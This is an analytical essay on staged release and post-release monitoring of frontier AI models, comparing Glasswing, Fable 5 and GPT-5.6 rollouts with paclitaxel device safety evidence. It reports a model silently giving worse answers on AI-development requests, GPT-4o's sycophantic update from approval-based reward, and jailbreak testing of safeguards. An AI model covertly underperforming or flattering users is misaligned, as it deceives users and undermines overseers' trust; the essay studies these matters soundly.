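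*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning, since some side effects appear only when more people use a technology and others only after enough time has passed. In this setting, the rule that does best in the worst case is a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator raises or lowers as evidence arrives. A developer may grow more slowly than the cap allows to avoid being stuck with a large system if bad news comes later. When the technology can grow only in a limited number of steps, this is also the only such rule that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

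The model assumes that the scale of the technology can never go down. That fits published weights, but a developer can reduce the use of a hosted model, so the argument for a strict cap is weaker there. The cap also has to respond to the right evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, partly because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm. Their earlier paper gives a reason to be cautious about that judgement, because people would also see little harm before a rare disaster.

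### Pausing early or late

The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies a developer that divides its computing power between customers, more capable models and safety research. A regulator wants to promise a ceiling on the monthly risk of irreversible loss of control over AI, and a development deadline so that a rival can't overtake. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so the regulator has to make both promises without knowing whether they are compatible.

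Gan takes his figures from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed ways to slow the development of advanced AI, but does not treat them as estimates. At full speed, development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The deadline allows 12 more months, or 30 in total. To meet the ceiling, safety research must cut the danger of the final model by a factor of 57, which takes nearly six halvings. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes 17.2. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

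One workable plan is to spend the first year entirely on safety research, then follow the original development schedule. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the schedule takes an eighth of the developer's computing power instead of half, and the rest can go to more safety research. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. But customers receive no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

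Gan also gives a test for each extra month of pause, which lowers the total risk when mA is greater than w. Here m is the safety knowledge gained that month (not lost benefit), A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger of standing still for a month. At the start of the scenario, mA is about 0.119 and w is about 0.002, so a pause clearly lowers the risk. After month 15.9, the existing model is so dangerous, and so little development remains, that a pause at the usual level of safety research adds risk. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing development can also add risk because people are exposed to dangerous models for longer. In that case, one rule that slows development raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

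This seems to conflict with Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later. The two differ because Bostrom puts most of the AI risk at launch and expects safety work to speed up once the finished system exists, whereas Gan also counts the danger of building and running the earlier models. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause works best at the start, even if research becomes three times as productive by the end. The best starting time moves to month 9.2 only if half of the early safety knowledge also becomes useless as models improve.

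A developer choosing when to pause should therefore ask how much of its early safety work will still apply to the final model. Some of it probably won't, since newer models' written reasoning has already become harder to monitor. But waiting until the final model to pause is risky if earlier models can cause serious harm.

### When a pilot is worth its cost

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) considers a company deciding whether to adopt AI now, run a pilot or wait. Full adoption earns money immediately, but the company can't recover the installation cost, and the system may benefit from only part of later improvements in AI. Waiting costs nothing but teaches the company nothing about its needs. A pilot costs a little and builds skills that the company can use if it adopts AI later.

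In one of Tewari's illustrations, where the installed system captures only 20% of later improvements, the pilot is worth 0.117 units, waiting 0.014 and full adoption −0.098. If the system captures 80%, full adoption is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Faster progress in AI can therefore be a reason to delay full adoption, because a company that commits today may be left with an outdated system.

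A pilot is better than waiting only when the expected value of the lessons from it exceeds its cost. Developers can apply the same test to a limited release. Better monitoring tools would still be useful after the model changed, but a list of one model's quirks might not be. Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI, models a company's profit rather than harm to the public. The company in his model can abandon a pilot and lose only what it spent, but a limited release can injure people who never took part.

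The models differ both in how people learn and in what they cannot undo:

| Model | Main source of learning or safety | Reversibility | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time passing | Harm that is hard to undo strengthens the case for waiting | Delay |
| Gans | Use of the technology | Being able to reverse adoption strengthens the case for early use | Speed |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo, hard limit | Development, observed mainly by the developer | Nobody can undo development | A pilot with a fixed boundary |
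| Koh and Sanguanmoo, speed limit | Both use and time | The technology's scale can't go down | Gradual growth under a changing cap |
| Bostrom | Safety work, most productive on the finished system | A failed launch is final | Speed, then a short delay |
| Gan | Safety research of unknown productivity | Loss of control is final | Early delay if the research works |
| Tewari | A pilot or full adoption | The company can abandon a pilot but can't recover the cost of full adoption | A pilot if its lessons are worth the cost |

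## Releasing in stages

A staged release gives a small group the system now and holds it back from everyone else until there is stronger assurance. How well this works depends on who gets the system first and whether anything the developer learns could lead it to stop the next stage.

Heart specialists sometimes combine angioplasty and bypass in a similar way. In a hybrid procedure, a surgeon grafts a chest-wall artery onto the most important coronary artery, often through a small cut between the ribs, and a cardiologist puts stents in the others. The patient gets the durable treatment where it matters most and avoids the full operation. A pooled analysis of more than 4,000 patients found that hybrid patients needed fewer transfusions and left hospital sooner than bypass patients, but their treatment cost more. The 2018 European guidelines said only that experienced centres may consider the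 hybrid procedure for some patients.

The comparison with a staged release is loose. A patient who has a hybrid procedure gets both angioplasty and bypass, whereas in a staged release some people get the system and others wait.

### Six choices

A plan for a staged release has to settle six things:

1. Who comes first? The people who would gain most from early access may reveal little about how others would misuse the system.
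2. Which safeguards apply to them? If the first group uses the system without filters, their use says nothing about how well the filters work.
3. How long does the stage last?
4. What will the developer measure?
5. What opens the next stage? An *exit test* is a result that the developer names in advance and must reach before it widens access. A date is not an exit test, because it arrives whatever the developer has learned.
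6. What closes the stage? The developer should also name the result that would make it narrow access again.

### GPT-2 and the origin of the practice

OpenAI introduced staged release in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write convincing paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

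Between stages, OpenAI looked for misuse of the smaller versions and worked with outside researchers to study how convincing readers found the text and whether software could detect it. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and its detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. Because OpenAI released the weights openly, it could withhold the next version if it found a problem, but it could not recall versions it had already released.

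OpenAI released the weaker versions of GPT-2 to everyone. In 2026, companies instead gave their strongest models to a few chosen users. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* likens Anthropic's 2026 launch to GPT-2's because both companies promoted worries about safety while withholding the model from most people. Such a launch can also serve as advertising, but whether the stage was useful depends on what it achieved and what the company learned, not on the company's motive.

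### Mythos Preview: a head start for defenders

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was to let these organisations find and repair flaws before attackers had a model this capable.

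Anthropic gave no date for wider release. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company said it first had to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. This extra stage is sensible because a safeguard failure does less damage on a weaker model.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the first group had few members from industries such as power, water and healthcare. An attack on any of these could do great harm, so the first group was a questionable choice if the purpose was to protect the public.

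Adding partners also adds risk, since each one brings another account that someone could steal or abuse. If each partner had a 0.1% chance of such a breach each year (an invented figure), the yearly chance of at least one breach would be about 5% with 50 partners and 18% with 200.

### What the head start produced

Partners checking their own software had impressive early results. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports that they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

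Progress was slower in open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself. By its estimate, it had reported 530 serious flaws as of May 22, and maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. The company reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but if that average covers only flaws already patched, it leaves out slower fixes that are still unfinished.

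The security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, and the industry's convention is to wait 90 days. But the company moved to a general release after nine weeks, before outsiders could check most of the first stage's results.

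By November, more evidence was public. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software and a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report.

| Open-source flaws at November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms judged real | 6,009 |
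| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that Anthropic sent directly, which may include false alarms | 3,225 |
| Flaws patched, according to the dashboard | 629 |
| Flaws marked fixed in the ledger | 217 |

Critics cite the last figure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by a company that sells data on software flaws, counted 217 ledger entries marked fixed, only 15 more than in September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers.

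The dashboard's count of patches is almost three times as high. The two counts already differed in September, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. By November, maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the reported flaws by the dashboard's count and 4% by the ledger's. Dividing the fixes by all 37,966 candidates gives a far lower share, but that measure is unfair because most candidates had never reached a maintainer.

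Some of VulnCheck's other criticisms are weaker. It takes a jump in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck also points out that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and doubts that the flaws were very dangerous. But we would also expect few attacks if defenders had patched the worst flaws first, so we can't tell from this figure whether the head start worked or was unnecessary.

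The criticism about quality is stronger. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, and maintainers 51.3%. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed or was assessing, he rejected 19 as not being security flaws and confirmed six, all of low severity. These results are compatible with those of the outside firms, who judged 94% of the candidates they reviewed to be real, because that figure includes flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix and leaves out reports that the firms never checked.

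The public figures also omit much of the benefit. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the ledger excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the ledger's total.

The head start therefore seems to have helped most where the organisation that found a flaw could also fix it. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In hindsight, the maintainers needed more help with repairs. Anthropic reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidate flaws and that human checking was still the bottleneck. Its new service lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves, which relieves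 Anthropic's reviewers but gives maintainers more work.

A longer first stage would not have cleared the backlog. The dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 in about two months. At that rate, fixing the other 4,458 reported flaws would take three to four years, although many will turn out not to need a fix. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Less than a month after that forecast, on June 26, OpenAI announced a model it described as competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting flaws.

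### How Anthropic decided to open the next stage

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On June 9, it released Fable 5 to the public and called its safeguards "robust enough". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months.

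The change was probably less sudden than it looks, since Anthropic had been improving the safeguards for months and may have been finishing its tests. But its condition included no number, so outsiders couldn't tell what had changed that week.

Anthropic published evidence about Fable's safeguards on the day of the release. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for many kinds of request, and found none. One partner tried harmful cyber requests both on their own and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

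This evidence is reassuring but limited, like any run of tests without a failure. If members of the public are as skilled as the testers and spend 1,000 hours a day trying, the result is still consistent with up to three successes a day, at 95% confidence. Anthropic accepted that some jailbreaks would remain and aimed to make them take enough time and effort that it could catch them before anyone used them widely.

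Whether Fable met the April condition is debatable. The bypass that led to the June withdrawal is weak evidence against the decision to release, because other models could reproduce the only exploit demonstrated with it. The institute's progress is more troubling, because Anthropic knew about it and released Fable anyway. If Anthropic had written in April that outside testers must fail for a set number of hours, it would have had to give the institute that time or explain publicly why it was changing the test.

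The release resembled a hybrid procedure more closely than Glasswing did, because Anthropic divided one model by type of use. Fable 5 redirected most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8, but more than 95% of sessions involved no redirection. Glasswing partners could use the same model, under the name Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to give some biology researchers a version with only the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted. Most users got nearly all the benefit immediately, while access to the dangerous abilities was limited to vetted groups.

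Anthropic has since widened access for those groups without opening it to everyone. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October the company merged Glasswing with another vetting programme to create three levels of access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the November model is still limited to vetted organisations, though security teams and life scientists can apply. A restricted stage can therefore become permanent, and a developer that expects this should say so, so that nobody plans for a general release that may never come.

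### GPT-5.6: thirteen days with selected partners

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, at the US government's request. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI gave the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback on them.

OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether ordinary users could still do their work. It warned partners that the filters might block or delay some harmless requests. Before the preview, it had run automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using computing power equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on one A100 AI chip. Human testing was to continue during the preview.

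The company promised a general release "in the coming weeks" but named no result that would allow or prevent it. In practice, the preview ended when the government approved the release. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials. The public release came on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. The changes suggest that the delay had some effect, but Altman's description is too general to show whether they came from users' experience, testers' attacks or officials' requests.

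OpenAI complied but objected to making this kind of government process "the long-term default". It argued that the process keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. That is a real drawback, but 13 days is a short delay, and the objection would be stronger if the process became longer or applied to every model. OpenAI wanted a repeatable process and had its own reason for a phased release, so it wasn't objecting to stages as such. Its request seems reasonable, because developers need written test requirements in order to prepare.

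### Release conditions and exit tests

The main developers publish frameworks that set out what they must do before releasing a dangerous model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "high" capability in areas such as biology or hacking. For models with "critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company reviews a safety case before externally launching a model that has reached a critical capability level.

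Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to tie specific safeguards more firmly to each level of capability. A February 2026 revision gave more weight to published risk reports and safety goals, which leaves more to the company's overall judgement. Of the three developers, OpenAI sets the clearest threshold for when extra safeguards become necessary, and Google DeepMind most directly requires an argument that the release is safe, in the form of a safety case. All three developers judge for themselves whether they have done enough.

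These frameworks set conditions for release, but they do not say how many people should get a model first or what should be required before more people get it. For example, GPT-5.6 had the same risk rating before and after its preview, so the rating can't have been what led OpenAI to move from the preview to the public release. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model's strongest version found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore rated it below "critical" in cybersecurity, and Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026) reports the same rating for biology at the public release.

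| Stage | Who had access | What was supposed to end it | Exit test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smaller versions, 2019 | Anyone | A review of misuse and outside research | A judgement, with no set threshold |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Safeguards strong enough for general release | Yes, but with no number |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Glasswing partners | Gradual expansion in consultation with the government | No |
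| Fable 5 in subscription plans, June 2026 | Subscribers, at no extra cost | June 22, with a return when computing capacity allowed | Date only |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June 2026 | About 20 partners | "The coming weeks" and government approval | Approximate date; no published test |

The subscription stages for Fable 5 were a way to manage demand. A developer should keep such steps separate from its safety stages, because having enough computers to serve more users is not evidence that the system is safe for them.

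### What gradual contact can teach

Supporters of gradual release want people to start using a system a few at a time because some faults show up only in real use. Both Anthropic releases support this. Glasswing showed on a large scale that finding flaws had become easier than fixing them, and the company shifted its support towards repairs. After the public release of Fable 5, AI researchers discovered that, without telling the user, it gave worse answers to some requests about building advanced AI. They protested, and according to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic quickly changed the model to notify users whenever it refuses such a request or passes it to a weaker model.

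One reply is that selected users are unrepresentative. If one customer in 1,000 would try to misuse a model, a random group of 20 would have only a 2% chance of including such a person, and a vetted group would have a smaller chance. A preview like GPT-5.6's can show whether filters interfere with legitimate work but reveals little about deliberate misuse. To test for misuse, the developer has to pay people to attack the system, as OpenAI did.

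Another reply is that slow harms do not appear within weeks. Suppose a harm comes to light at a constant hazard, after an average of τ days. A stage of T days then reveals it with probability

1 − e^(−T/τ).

If τ is 180 days, a 13-day preview has a 7% chance of revealing the harm. Nine weeks, the time between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, gives a 30% chance, and a year gives 87%. The chances would be lower for many slow harms, because they can't appear at all in the first few months. Making every stage last a year would sacrifice much of the benefit, so a developer will usually have to open the next stage based on evidence about fast harms. It should then say that it hasn't tested for the slow ones.

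Critics also object that early access gives the chosen users an advantage over everyone else. Glasswing's launch partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, and members received a general-purpose model, so they could learn to use it for more than security. For example, Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, while customers of other banks had no such protection.

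Anthropic can reply that fixing widely used software protects people far beyond its partners. It estimated that a major attack on most of the organisations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. This justifies early access for security work, but not for unrelated commercial work. A developer can reduce the unfairness by publishing its selection criteria, letting others apply, and limiting early use to the purpose it chose the group for. The same applies when a government helps choose the group. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics worry a system with no published criteria or appeals would let officials discriminate between companies.

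### A plan for the model that finds software flaws

The table gives a possible first stage for the model in the running example. The numbers are invented, and a real developer would have to justify its own.

| Choice | Plan |
|---|---|
| Who comes first | 60 organisations, half of them open-source projects with paid help for repairs, chosen by published criteria |
| Safeguards | Partners may scan only their own code; outside testers attack the version meant for the public |
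| Length | At least 6 weeks, with a decision by week 12 |
| Measurements | Share of serious flaws fixed within 30 days of a report; share of harmless requests blocked; hours needed to get past the safeguards |
| What opens the next stage | Half of serious flaws fixed within 30 days; under 2% of harmless requests blocked; no universal jailbreak in 2,000 hours of outside testing |
| What closes this one | Anyone uses a partner's account to attack a system without permission |

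The test for repairs measures how quickly maintainers fix newly reported problems, because requiring them to clear the whole backlog could keep the model restricted for years. The testers attack the public version because the partners won't be using it.

At week 12 the developer would publish the results. If the model failed a test, the developer could fix the fault and set a new date, or keep the model restricted. The developer should also decide in advance how to respond if a rival releases a similar model without safeguards in week 5. Attackers would then have much of what the hold was meant to keep from them, and defenders would need access sooner. The developer might then drop the test for repairs, but it should keep the test for jailbreaks if its model would still give attackers something the rival's does not.

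## Watching for late harm and deciding when to stop

The early stages of a release can't test for slow harms, so the developer has to keep monitoring for them once everyone has the system. It should also decide beforehand how much evidence of harm would make it stop. Doctors faced this problem in December 2018, when an analysis suggested that a drug coating on balloons and stents used in leg arteries was killing patients years after treatment. Researchers halted several trials, and specialists still disagree about the risk for patients with milder disease.

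### The paclitaxel alarm

Paclitaxel slows the tissue growth that can narrow an artery again after angioplasty. In *Risk of Death Following Application of Paclitaxel-Coated Balloons and Stents* (2018), Konstantinos Katsanos and colleagues pooled 28 randomised trials that compared coated with uncoated devices in 4,663 patients. Of these patients, 89% had intermittent claudication, the milder form of the disease, which causes pain on walking.

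| Time since treatment | Trials | Patients | Dead, coated | Dead, uncoated | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 28 | 4,432 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.08 (0.72 to 1.61) |
| 2 years | 12 | 2,316 | 7.2% | 3.8% | 1.68 (1.15 to 2.47) |
| Up to 5 years | 3 | 863 | 14.7% | 8.1% | 1.93 (1.27 to 2.93) |

A doctor who checked only the first year would have found nothing wrong. The later figures were alarming, but they came from far fewer patients. Katsanos and colleagues also found more excess deaths at higher doses, which is often a sign that a drug is the cause, and reported 99% certainty that the result was not a false positive. That figure accounted only for chance, not for patients whom the original investigators had lost track of. Endovascular Today's *No Mortality Difference Found With Paclitaxel-Coated Devices in Interim Analysis* (2020) described these lost patients as a considerable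 problem in those trials.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looked at three trials with 1,090 patients and found a similar gap. After five years, 19.8% of patients with coated devices had died, compared with 12.7% of the others, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *No higher risk of death with paclitaxel-coated devices, FDA says*. The agency warned doctors against using the devices routinely.

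*The ups and downs of paclitaxel-coated balloons and paclitaxel eluting stents* (Müller-Hülsbeck, Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction to one trial's five-year report, which had swapped the death rates of its two groups. The correct rates were 16.9% with the coated stent and 10.2% with the comparison treatment, so some of the evidence of late harm had been in print for years but attributed to the wrong group. A manufacturer also found a programming error in its own safety data. Late harm is easy to miss if only one team handles the records, so an AI developer should have somebody else recalculate its main results from the raw data.

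### What the pause in BASIL-3 cost

The BASIL-3 trial was comparing plain balloons, drug-coated balloons and drug-releasing stents in patients with chronic limb-threatening ischaemia. Its management group stopped recruitment on December 12, 2018. The UK medicines regulator then asked independent experts to review the evidence. They concluded that doctors could keep using paclitaxel devices in patients with severe disease, but only within a randomised trial, and recommended that BASIL-3 continue. It reopened on September 16, 2019, after the investigators obtained new ethical approval.

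The pause lasted nine months, but it probably delayed the trial by more than that. The Vascular Society's *BASIL-3* (2019) reports that 411 patients had joined before the pause and that the investigators needed just under 500. They had been recruiting about 12 patients a month, so they could have finished recruiting in roughly seven more months. After reopening, they took almost two years to recruit the last 70, or about three a month. The Covid-19 pandemic explains much of that slowdown, but without the pause they would probably have finished recruiting before the pandemic began.

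Patients outside the trials may have been harmed too. Interventional News' *Study finds adverse outcomes after decreased use of paclitaxel-coated devices* describes an analysis of more than 270,000 US Medicare patients. Use of drug-coated balloons fell from 25% of endovascular procedures before the alarm to 18% in 2019. The combined rate of death and major amputation was higher after the alarm, but the increase came from deaths, while amputations fell. If giving up a device that keeps leg arteries open had harmed patients, we would expect amputations to rise. A comparison of two periods also can't separate the effect of the alarm from other changes in patients and care, so this is weak evidence that the warning caused deaths.

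The experts restricted the devices to settings where researchers could learn whether they were dangerous, instead of banning them or leaving doctors to decide. A developer that suspects a late harm could follow their example and stop adding ordinary users, but keep the system running for a group it can compare with people who don't have access to it.

### Seven years of further evidence

As a condition of the restart, the regulator required an analysis of deaths in BASIL-3 that combined the two groups treated with drug-coated devices. Popplewell, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term mortality rate and clinical outcomes*, found no sign of extra deaths. At five years, 53% of patients treated with drug-coated devices and 54% of those treated with plain balloons had died.

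That is reassuring for patients with severe disease, but it is much weaker evidence about patients with claudication, who made up most of the original analysis. Over half the BASIL-3 patients died within five years whatever treatment they had, and Popplewell and colleagues point out that many may therefore not have lived long enough for a late effect of the drug to matter. The investigators also had not designed the trial to measure differences in deaths.

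The Swedish SWEDEPAD trials covered both kinds of patient. Their investigators also paused in December 2018, looked at their own death records and decided to resume. They lost no patients to follow-up, because Sweden's personal identity numbers link its registries. In 2020 they said their data made an increase in deaths very unlikely, but average follow-up was only two and a half years. Nordanstig, James and colleagues (2025) published the final results in *Paclitaxel-coated versus uncoated devices for infrainguinal endovascular revascularisation*. Among patients with claudication, the death rate over five years was significantly higher with coated devices. At the rates they measured, about 20% of these patients would die within five years with a coated device and 15% with an uncoated one.

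| Study | Disease | Patients | Follow-up | Hazard of death, coated against uncoated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWEDEPAD 1 and 2, interim | Both | 2,289 | Mean 2.5 years | 1.06 (0.92 to 1.22) |
| SWEDEPAD 1, final | Severe | 2,355 | Up to 5 years | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.17) |
| BASIL-3 | Severe | 480 | Median 5.6 years in survivors | 0.83 (0.64 to 1.07) |
| SWEDEPAD 2, five years | Claudication | 1,136 | 5 years | 1.47 (1.09 to 1.98) |
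| SWEDEPAD 2, whole period | Claudication | 1,136 | Median 7.1 years | 1.18 (0.94 to 1.48) |
| SAFE-PAD, not randomised | Both | 168,553 | Median 4.3 years | 0.98 (0.97 to 0.99) |

Fanelli, Holden and colleagues (2026), in *When should clinical practice guidelines change?*, think the five-year excess may be chance. Deaths were not the trial's main outcome, the difference was no longer significant over the whole follow-up period, and nobody has found how such small amounts of the drug could kill people years later. These are good points, but the paper describes the excess as limited to the fifth year, whereas Nordanstig and colleagues report it for the five years together, which makes it harder to dismiss as one unlucky year. The result for the whole follow-up period makes a near doubling of deaths unlikely but is compatible with a moderate increase.

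A very large study reduces the role of chance, but it can still be biased if doctors chose which patients got which device. *Drug-coated vs non-drug-coated devices for femoropopliteal artery interventions* (Kim, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on SAFE-PAD, a study designed with the FDA that used insurance records of patients whose doctors had chosen the device. It found more repeat procedures with coated devices, although the coating is meant to prevent them. Doctors may have used coated devices for the most difficult arteries. A French study of 259,137 patients found 14% fewer deaths after coated devices, a larger benefit than we would expect from a coating on a balloon.

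The FDA withdrew its warning in July 2023 based on an updated analysis of the randomised trials, most of which had five years of data. It also cited five other studies, but the FDA's *Paclitaxel-Coated Devices to Treat Peripheral Arterial Disease Unlikely to Increase Risk* (2023) gives their average or median follow-up as only 1.7 to 3.5 years. European vascular surgeons have since become more cautious. Interventional News' *SWEDEPAD 2 prompts guideline update for asymptomatic PAD and intermittent claudication* reports that they would now consider the devices for claudication only in selected patients whose arteries have narrowed again.

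The disagreement is partly about the benefit. In SWEDEPAD 2, coated devices gave patients no better quality of life after a year, and even an uncertain risk of death is hard to justify for a treatment that doesn't make patients feel better. Fanelli and colleagues reply that earlier trials found 40% to 60% fewer repeat procedures, a benefit that a questionnaire at one year could miss. A developer will have the same argument over a popular feature. Removing a feature takes weaker evidence of harm if it does less for users.

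### Stopping for harm without stopping for noise

Large trials usually have a data monitoring committee, a small group independent of the investigators. Its members see the results for each treatment while the trial is running. The investigators normally don't, so early trends can't influence which patients they enrol or how they treat them. The committee can recommend stopping if one treatment is clearly worse. It usually only advises, so investigators can decline its requests, as they did in EXCEL.

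Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If two treatments are equally good and the committee looks at the growing results five times, stopping if the P value is ever below 0.05, it will wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a single look. The Haybittle-Peto rule, proposed in the 1970s, limits this by requiring much stronger evidence at the early looks. A common version stops the trial early only for a P value below 0.001 and keeps the usual 0.05 for the final analysis. With four early looks and one final one, the chance of a false alarm is then at most 4 × 0.1% + 5% = 5.4%. Bradbury and colleagues applied the rule in BASIL-3, where the committee received an analysis about once a year.

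BASIL-3 paused because of an alarm from outside the trial, not because of the rule. The outside evidence would not have met the rule anyway, since a rough calculation from the confidence interval gives the five-year result of Katsanos and colleagues a P value of about 0.002. The BASIL-3 data could not have answered the question in 2018 either, because patients had joined only in the previous three years. A strict stopping rule protects a trial against noise in its own results, but investigators also need a plan for evidence of harm from outside the trial.

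Developers can check for harm much more often than a trial committee does, so they risk more false alarms. Suppose a developer compares a new system with an old one every week, using fresh data each time, and the two are equally safe. With a significance threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%. With a threshold of 0.001, it is about 5%. A developer that tracks 20 separate outcomes will still get about one false alarm a year at the stricter threshold, so it should name a few main outcomes and treat alarms on the others as reasons to investigate further.

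A strict threshold also misses real harm unless the groups are large. Suppose 2% of the old system's users develop some problem in a year, and 2.3% of the new system's users do. The developer has about a 3% chance of reaching a P value below 0.001 with 10,000 people in each group, and about a 91% chance with 100,000. A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily compare groups that large, but a small pilot can't, so the lack of an alarm in a small pilot is only weak evidence that the new system is safe.

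The developer can use different thresholds for different responses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking an alarm will take three months and that, if the alarm is real, current and new users will suffer 200 units of harm in that time.

| Response while checking | Cost of the response | Harm prevented if the alarm is real | Net gain at 10% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
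| Accept no new users | 5 | 100 | +5 |
| Withdraw the system | 60 | 200 | −40 |

If the alarm has a 10% chance of being real, the best response is to stop accepting new users. Withdrawal becomes better only if that chance is above 55%, so it needs much stronger evidence than a limited, temporary step does. But if the possible harm were 2,000 units and each response still prevented the same share of it, withdrawal would be the best choice even at 10%.

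### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 went wrong even though the company had tested it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of a user's stored history and fresher data. It also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

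Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept the model from being too agreeable. The updated model flattered people. It also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

| Check before release | Result |
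|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | None existed in the release process |

OpenAI released the update because users had responded well in a trial, despite a few testers' unfavorable impressions, and now calls that decision wrong. The trial was less independent than it looked because its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had just begun using in training. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that counts approval. The ratings had been a useful surrogate for helpfulness, but they became a poor one once OpenAI trained the model to raise them.

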